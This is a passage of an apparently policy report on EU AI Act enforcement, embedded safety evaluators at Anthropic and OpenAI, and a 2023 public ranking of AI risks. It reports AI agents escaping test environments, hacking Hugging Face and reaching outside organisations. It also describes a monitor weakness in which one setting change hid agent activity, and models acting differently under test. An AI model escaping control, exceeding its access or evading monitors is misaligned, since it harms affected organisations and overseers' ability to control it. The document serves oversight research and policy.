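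The last months of drafting caused the most concern. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited written feedback until 30 March, and the final text appeared more than three months later. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. If they are right, this access matters more than the earlier workshops, because those without it had no chance to object to changes made in June, whereas they could object to changes in the second draft before the third appeared.

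Companies had the opposite complaint. Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, argued that the drafting had gone "off track early" by ignoring what lawmakers had agreed in the AI Act. On this view, the chairs were using a guide to the law to add duties that the law does not contain. This would be a serious fault, because the chairs were not elected, unlike the politicians who passed the Act. But the Act's requirements to assess and reduce systemic risks are so general that someone would see any useful guide as adding to them.

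The Commission presented the process as inclusive and transparent, and described the workshops as a supplement to the open meetings. The chairs said in each draft that they were trying to make their work as accessible as possible. These statements predate the campaigners' report and do not address its main point, that some participants had more opportunity than others to persuade the drafters.

There is a good case for talking to developers separately. They know the most about their models, they would have to carry out the measures, and they may be unwilling to discuss security in front of 1,000 people. But in a closed workshop, nobody else can contradict a developer who calls a test impracticable. The Commission could have kept most of the benefit of separate talks by publishing a summary of each workshop and giving other participants time to reply.

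### What changes between drafts reveal about influence

Campaigners and companies both judged the process by its successive drafts, but the drafts are weaker evidence than either side suggested. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned that feedback they had included might not survive into the final version, and that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not yet reached it.

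Even a lasting change in a company's favour may have had other causes. Meta attacked the second draft, and the third had a shorter list of compulsory risks, but member states, academics or the chairs themselves may have wanted the same thing. The chairs had adopted a principle of proportionality in the first draft, which would have led them to cut duties that seemed excessive.

Critics also need to count the requests that failed. If a company asks for 40 changes and gets ten, a campaigner can cite the ten as proof of capture, while the company can claim nobody listened because the other 30 were rejected. The two figures give a better picture of the company's influence when they are considered together and compared with the success rate of civil society groups.

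Better evidence would be a dated submission whose unusual wording later appeared in the Code, on a point no other participant had raised. Corporate Europe Observatory's use of internal papers and interviews is a step towards this. Outsiders can rarely go further, because participants sent their comments to the organisers through forms and surveys, and the first draft credits "hundreds of participants" collectively. If the Commission had published every submission alongside the chairs' response, as many regulators do when they consult on a rule, the dispute would have been much easier to settle.

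Developers had more access than others, and the final text is easier on them than the first draft in its list of risks and its provisions on outside evaluators. The record does not show how much their access contributed to these changes. Unequal access is a fault even if it changed nothing in the text, since people who lose an argument have less reason to accept the result if they could not hear the other side's case.

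### Legal effect and signatories

A company can show that it meets its obligations under the AI Act by signing the Code and following it. Companies that do not sign must show this by other means. The first draft already stated that following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

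EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that those three companies signed the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to find its own way to meet the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

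Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta must still obey the Act, however, and by refusing it has given up the clearest way to prove that it does.

The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

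The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The AI Office's powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

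### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a company to take corrective measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales, which would be $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to examine it.

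These powers go well beyond those of the British and American institutes, which depend on companies' consent. They also let the Commission challenge a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable, although the Code leaves the initial judgement to the company. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

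According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft and monitor their use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

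The public gained a small role in verification at the same time. Anyone can report a suspected breach through a new complaints tool, and people who work with a developer can use a confidential whistleblower channel. These tools suit visible harms, such as discrimination by a model, but a user is unlikely to notice that a company skipped a test for biological weapons.

The Act's advisory bodies give outsiders a more regular role. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that members of the Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and the other to represent non-commercial ones. This arrangement is more balanced than the developers' workshops, but the forum only advises. The Scientific Panel, made up mostly of academics, also only advises. The European Commission convened it on 9 October to discuss AI models escaping human control.

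The panel had recent cases to consider from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the office asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments as a result.

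In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, and to follow up its questions to developers with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

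Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

An investigation would have to settle whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the AI Office has authority over them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The first draft of the Code partly supports this reading, since one of its objectives was to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption applies, European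 regulators will have hardly any power over a model that does damage before its developer releases it, despite their strong powers over models on the market.

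## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that European regulators are examining both happened while the companies were testing models internally. Outside evaluators who tested only finished models would have been too late to prevent either. In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies promised to host embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic began hosting them in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November.

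### What a test through an interface misses

Third-party evaluators have mostly worked through an API, a connection that lets them send prompts to a model and read its answers. This can reveal whether a model is able to explain how to make a toxin. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains why API access reveals much less about the risks of a company's own use of the model. Developers now let AI agents write code, run experiments, and help train and monitor other models. The danger depends on which tasks the agents get, which systems they can enter, and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved. An evaluator who sees only prompts and answers cannot check any of this. Developers hold most of the logs and data that would help, as Kalkar and colleagues note.

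In a small trial in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had one staff member spend three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The staff member found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors became much less likely to examine it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

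To see why such a flaw matters, suppose a monitor catches 95 of every 100 harmful actions it examines, but a fifth of the agents' activity never reaches it. The company then catches only 76 of every 100 harmful actions. An outsider with a copy of the monitor could measure its 95 per cent catch rate, but would need to trace activity through the company's systems to discover that a fifth was missing.

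Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the article, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But METR's trial supports Apollo's argument that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

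Embedding also has a security advantage for the company. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, which an attacker could steal, whereas an evaluator on site can use a company computer in a locked room. But evaluators who work in the office also overhear conversations, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that they should have to wait before joining a competitor, much as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

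Evaluators working inside a company can still lack the evidence they need. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to analyze that they had to delegate a large part of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

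### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start. The table gives the main options and the paper's recommendations.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what the agents can do, alignment of the models | At least all three |
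| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
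| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Whom do they warn? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government | The employee first, then the board if the problem is serious or unresolved |

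(Alignment here means that a model does what its developers intend and does not, for example, deceive them or cheat on its tasks.)

The case for a continuous presence is that a company's internal systems change all the time. A six-week review in spring reveals little about the monitors in autumn, after the company has given its agents new tools and permissions. But continuous work needs the most people, and few organisations have staff who can do it (see section 1).

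Charnock and colleagues would give the company a narrow right to remove sensitive information from the published report. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. They also mention that a contract could let a hesitant company withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would let them block the whole report, and they would be most tempted to do so when the findings were bad.

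The paper is more cautious about warnings to governments, recommending them only as embedded assessments mature, and only for particularly serious problems that a company has failed to fix. Until then, an evaluator who discovers a serious danger can report it no higher than the company's board. The board may well act, but it also has to weigh the downsides of acting, which would fall on the company and not on a public authority.

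### Comparing the arrangements

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Six METR staff received company computers and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

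Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI divided its programme among four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an initial focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to assess the company's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to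 monitor and debug training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* both describe narrower and shorter work than METR's at Anthropic.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
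| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Two reports | One report |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

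Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI has no general veto over Apollo's or Transluce's findings either, but two of its terms work like a veto on some of what they learn. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact another way, though it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although internal use is the main reason for having evaluators on site.

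OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which was that companies should have time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company's tests are poor, since nobody can use that information to attack the company. A fixed deadline would prevent a long repair from delaying publication for just as long.

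Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for independent evaluators, had published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September, before either company announced its terms. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories work for Transluce or METR and so have a professional interest in good terms for evaluators. The letter's five conditions concern independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

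The two companies differ most in the access they give evaluators. The Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to this. OpenAI's arrangement does not, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

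NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. When contacted by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read Slack, where staff message one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

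The restrictions matter because employees often know about undocumented problems. An employee worried about a weak monitor may not want to raise it through a process that the company supervises. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. This criticism seems right, though a pilot may be a sensible start if the fuller assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 takes place.

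The Forum wants several evaluators covering a range of risk areas, and wants them to be free to report disagreements with each other and with the company. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on variety, with four organisations on site. At Anthropic, only METR has close to an employee's access, so readers have no equally informed second opinion.

On independence, the letter rules out evaluators that the company owns or governs, payments that depend on the findings, and other significant business between the two. Goodfire fits these conditions poorly because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Accenture is a doubtful case at Anthropic because the two companies announced a multi-year commercial partnership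 in December 2025.

The Forum accepts temporary redactions that protect intellectual property, security or privacy, but even legitimate redactions can leave readers with little evidence to judge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks of internal agents at four developers, states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

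METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about AI systems building their successors and led to calls for new regulation. So a heavily redacted report can still influence public debate. But outsiders could not check whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

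Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition for a voluntary arrangement to meet. The Forum wants evaluators to be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident of their funding even if their findings embarrass the company. Transluce has a partial safeguard because it can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. But Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and it has not settled the details with OpenAI. Even an unpaid evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

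### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

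This is less reassuring than it appears, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, and the main reason for thinking the risk low will weaken as it succeeds. The case for low risk would then depend more on the safeguards, and METR judged the evidence for them to be poor. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

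METR had also seen examples that the public version leaves out, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if a company has good reasons for withholding each example, the omissions together can give readers too favourable a view.

The review probably drew little on the work of the six METR staff at Anthropic, because it appeared five days after the company announced their access and assessed the situation in July. Before then, METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports by studying documents and asking questions. For an earlier review, of a section on automated research, it read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists these sources). The October review also used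 unpublished material, and its criticism of the monitoring suggests that a company can learn something unwelcome from evaluators who don't work on site. But these evaluators depend on the company to choose the material well, whereas someone on site can look for what the company left out.

Calling a risk "low" also leaves its size unspecified. The American security professionals in section 3 differed at least twentyfold over how much catastrophic risk to accept, and people at either end might call their own limit low. Agreement between METR and Anthropic that the risk is low therefore doesn't show that other people would accept it.

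### Whether companies act on findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest study of what happens after outsiders report a problem. A team led by Stephen Casper of Harvard University collected 449 reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the team classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks.

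They then looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the findings. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 per cent) had no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

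The 86 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the share of these findings that companies left unaddressed. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced a new safeguard without mentioning the report that prompted it, would count as not having responded. Some useful responses change a document rather than a model. In May 2026, for instance, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise a published risk report along lines that METR's updated review had anticipated.

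Even so, outsiders could confirm a proportionate response to only 25 of the 179 findings. If companies are fixing most of the problems, they could easily raise this figure by publishing what they did. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers follow each embedded assessment with a report listing the recommendations they will adopt and a plan for doing so. Casper also worked on that paper, so this agreement is not independent support. The Belfer researchers make a similar case by comparing AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal procedures for access, repairs and follow-up.

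### Evidence, scope and independence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) captures one objection to embedding, which is that an evaluator may be free to look around a company and still lack a sound test to apply there. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability is particularly difficult for embedded work. Scientists usually check a surprising result by having another group repeat the experiment, but other groups can't do so if only METR has access to the systems concerned.

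Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, worry more about what evaluators are asked to examine. Their *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and an employer could comply by commissioning the audit while hiring much as before.

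The warning applies to OpenAI's first phase. All four organisations will work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which matter a great deal after the incidents of summer 2026. But a good report from each of them would provide no evidence about privacy or children's safety, which most respondents in the Annenberg surveys expected AI to harm. A company could still cite the reports as proof that independent experts had examined it. Miranda Bogen, one of the CDT researchers, signed the Forum's letter, so she evidently sees this as a reason to design assessments better rather than abandon them.

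Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the arrangement altogether, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors generally have to withdraw if they have such close relationships with people at the firm they audit.

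Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's two most critical publications on Anthropic. The October review is evidence that METR's staff can criticise people they know, and that Anthropic will let them. The objection about authority remains. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners get their access from the law, while METR gets its access from Anthropic. The small size of the field makes this worse. METR now works inside both companies, so a dispute with either would affect a large part of the independent scrutiny of frontier AI.

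### Pooled funding, audit levels and mandatory audits

One way to meet the Forum's condition on funding would be for each developer to pay into a common pool, with a separate body choosing and paying the evaluators. Suppose five developers each contribute $10 million a year. If one leaves because of an unfavorable report, the pool loses a fifth of its money, whereas an evaluator funded only by that developer would lose all its funding.

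A pool run by the developers would be no more independent than the cross-industry bodies that Newman and colleagues rejected. Contributions would have to be compulsory, and developers could not be allowed to influence which evaluator gets which assignment. Companies would object to admitting people they had not chosen, but the body running the pool could let them screen evaluators for security risks and conflicts of interest, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff.

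Pooled funding would also leave evaluators dependent on companies for access. Transluce takes no payment but still needs OpenAI's permission for everything it wants to see. Its modest remedy is to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

A second proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. These labels would make it easier to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, since "embedded" now covers both Transluce's six weeks with selected tests and METR's open-ended work at Anthropic. A legislature could also require a particular level.

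The argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones can put the companies that agree to them at a disadvantage. A company that invites evaluators in may suffer bad publicity or have the evaluators' records used against it in court, while a competitor that keeps them out avoids both. Charnock and colleagues expect this to discourage some companies from taking part or from granting much access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described third-party assessments as something companies use "where appropriate" to supplement their internal teams' work. A legal duty would remove that choice, and with it the disadvantage. Amodei's proposal would make embedded evaluators compulsory in the United States, and the EU's code already requires outside evaluators for some model tests, with exceptions.

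Illinois has gone furthest in law. Its SB 315 requires the yearly audits mentioned in section 1, in which a third party checks whether a large frontier developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. However, the developer selects the auditor. The audit also takes the company's framework largely as given, so a company that has made few firm promises can pass without having reduced the risk very much. Lawmakers could have a public body assign the auditors, but they would also need to specify what a framework must contain.

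### Can evaluators stand in for the public?

Few citizens could find a flaw in how Anthropic classifies its agents' activity, and the company would not give them the access to look for one. They need specialists to check for them, just as investors rely on accountants. Most Americans seem content with that, based on the Gallup survey in section 3.

An evaluator can verify a company's claims on the public's behalf without having the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. In the invented example of section 1, an evaluator inside the company could improve the estimate of p1 − p0, the attacker's extra chance of success, or discover that the monitors miss a fifth of what the agents do, but neither would determine what the limit, T, should be. METR's staff know more than almost anyone about how a model might escape its developers' control, but they have no more authority to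 set that limit than the virologist in section 1.

Evaluators are also poorly placed to represent people they rarely meet. METR's staff share offices and friendships with people who build AI, which may help them understand the technology but does not make them typical of the people it affects. Accountants have legal duties to the investors who rely on them, whereas an embedded evaluator's formal obligations are mostly to the company, through its contract and confidentiality agreement.

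One remedy would be to let people outside the companies decide some of what evaluators look for. A parliamentary committee or a citizens' panel could ask whether a company's monitors would detect an agent entering a hospital's systems. An embedded team could then investigate and publish a plain answer without revealing how the monitors work. For now, the company and the evaluator settle the scope. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as its work proceeds, but patients whose records are at risk have no way to request an investigation from Transluce.

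## A public ranking of AI risks for OpenAI in 2023

Companies and evaluators mostly decide between themselves what to test. But in June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a small American non-profit, asked 1,000 members of the public which AI risks they wanted measured. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the project's report, calls OpenAI a "committed audience", meaning that the company agreed to meet some of the participants, consider the results and respond to them. Foundations paid for the work, so the organisers did not depend on OpenAI's money.

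### How the exercise worked

The organisers recruited a sample that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They told recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. Over two weeks, participants compared statements about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public".

They did this on All Our Ideas, a website for running what Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, call pairwise wiki surveys. The site shows two statements, the participant picks one or chooses "I can't decide", and another pair appears. Participants can vote on as many or as few pairs as they like. They can also submit their own statements, which later participants vote on if the organiser approves them. An ordinary poll with an "other" box also collects new answers, but other participants don't vote on them.

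The organisers wrote 92 statements so that the first participants had something to compare. The statements covered which harms matter, whom they affect, and who should measure and reduce them. The organisers aimed to find risks for which researchers could develop model evaluations, partly because new evaluations can be added to existing ones. If people worry about both manipulation and bias, for example, researchers can design a test for each.

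Participants added 44 statements that passed moderation, bringing the total to 136. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, irrelevant remarks and anything they judged impossible to act on, and reworded some confusing entries. OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. The Collective Intelligence Project did not say whether these users' votes counted towards the ranking. If they did, the voters were less representative than the 1,000 recruits.

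### The priority score

The site converts the votes into a score from 0 to 100 for each statement. The Collective Intelligence Project calls this the priority score and describes it as a ratio of wins to losses, but a score of 67 obviously does not mean 67 wins for every loss. Salganik and Levy give the formula that the website used when they wrote, and it presumably still applied in 2023. If a statement has won w comparisons and lost l, then:

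Score = 100 × (w + 1) / ((w + 1) + (l + 1))

A statement's score is the percentage of comparisons it won, with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss added. A new statement therefore starts at 50, and a single early vote cannot move it to 0 or 100.

Suppose participants cast ten votes on three invented statements. A is that people understand how AI works, B is that AI does not spread false information, and C is that chatbots do not pretend to be human. A beats B by three votes to one, A beats C by two to one, and B beats C by two to one.

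| Statement | Wins | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 100 × 6/9 = 67 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 100 × 4/9 = 44 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 100 × 3/8 = 38 |

The score is relative. If all ten voters were very worried about chatbots that pretend to be human (C), but slightly more worried about the other two risks, C would still come last.

Salganik and Levy acknowledge that the formula counts votes rather than voters, so someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. If one person now voted five times for B over A, A would fall to 43 and B would rise to 64. Repeating a vote on purpose would be hard in the real survey, because the site chooses the pairs and the 136 statements make 9,180 possible pairs. But some people vote much more than others, and a representative sample of people may not produce a representative sample of votes.

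The simple formula's other weakness is that it gives a win over a popular statement the same weight as a win over an unpopular one. Salganik and Levy's preferred method avoids both problems by estimating how much each person values each statement, then calculating the chance that a random participant would choose a given statement over another random one. This takes many hours to compute, so the website uses the simple formula. In the two surveys they studied, scores from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.95.

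The simple score is therefore a fair guide to the broad order, but not to small differences. The Collective Intelligence Project's report gives no margins of error. If each statement had appeared in 300 votes, for example, a score of 65 would have a margin of about five points either way, more than the gap between first and fifth place.

### What ranked highest and lowest

The table paraphrases the statements at each end of the ranking.

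| Position | What participants might want to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and do not over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls can check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block answers to harmful questions | 64 |
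| 4 | People use AI to help others, not to hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and those with access to its development are open about what each part does | 63 |
| 132 | People do not become overly attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| 133 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | Governments regulate AI like nuclear weapons, because it is dangerous | 35 |
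| 135 | AI models are free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
| 136 | Regulations and disclaimers go, and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements, although they had contributed less than a third of the pool. If authorship had no effect on ranking, the odds against this would be about 330 to 1. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the survey platform, concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda rather than just confirming it.

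Participants' statements may have done well partly because they varied more in quality than the organisers' statements. In 2010 the New York mayor's office used the same site to ask how to make the city greener. It started with 25 ideas of its own, and residents' suggestions took eight of the top ten places. Salganik and Levy found that the residents' ideas scored lower on average than the office's, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more, so they included some of the worst ideas as well as most of the best. Participants in the AI survey wrote fewer statements than the organisers, so only the variation could explain their success in the same way. The two lowest-ranked statements also read as if participants wrote them, which fits this explanation.

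Broad wording may have helped too. Hardly anyone would vote against using AI to help people, so that statement could beat almost any narrower one, even though it gives an evaluator nothing to test. The winning idea in New York, to ban fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water, was much more specific. Small differences in wording also seem to have mattered. A statement about misinformation came eighth and one about disinformation came 35th, though few voters would have clearly distinguished the two. The statement ranked 133rd seems to be missing a "not". If voters saw it in that form, its low score may mean that they dislike models that flatter their users, rather than that they don't care about flattery.

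Voters may have chosen the top statement for either of its two halves. The Collective Intelligence Project describes overreliance as the public's leading concern. But when it grouped the statements into 15 categories, understanding ranked second by average score and effects on people's thinking skills ranked twelfth. The votes are better evidence that people want to understand AI than that they fear depending on it.

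Oversight, understanding and governance were the three highest-ranked categories, above every specific type of risk. Misuse came next, followed by poor or untruthful performance, then "advanced AI" risks such as systems taking over. Fear of overbearing regulation came last.

These averages depend on how the organisers grouped the statements. The oversight category had five statements, for instance, while governance had 32, which makes governance's high average more impressive. But ranking governance above a specific risk does not mean caring less about that risk. Someone very worried about biological weapons could sensibly vote for oversight, since it might prevent those and other harms.

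Participants also did not want as much regulation as possible. The proposal to treat AI like nuclear weapons ranked third from last, close to the proposals for less control. Because participants only ranked concerns, the exercise can help decide which harms to examine but not how much risk to accept.

### Six participants meet OpenAI

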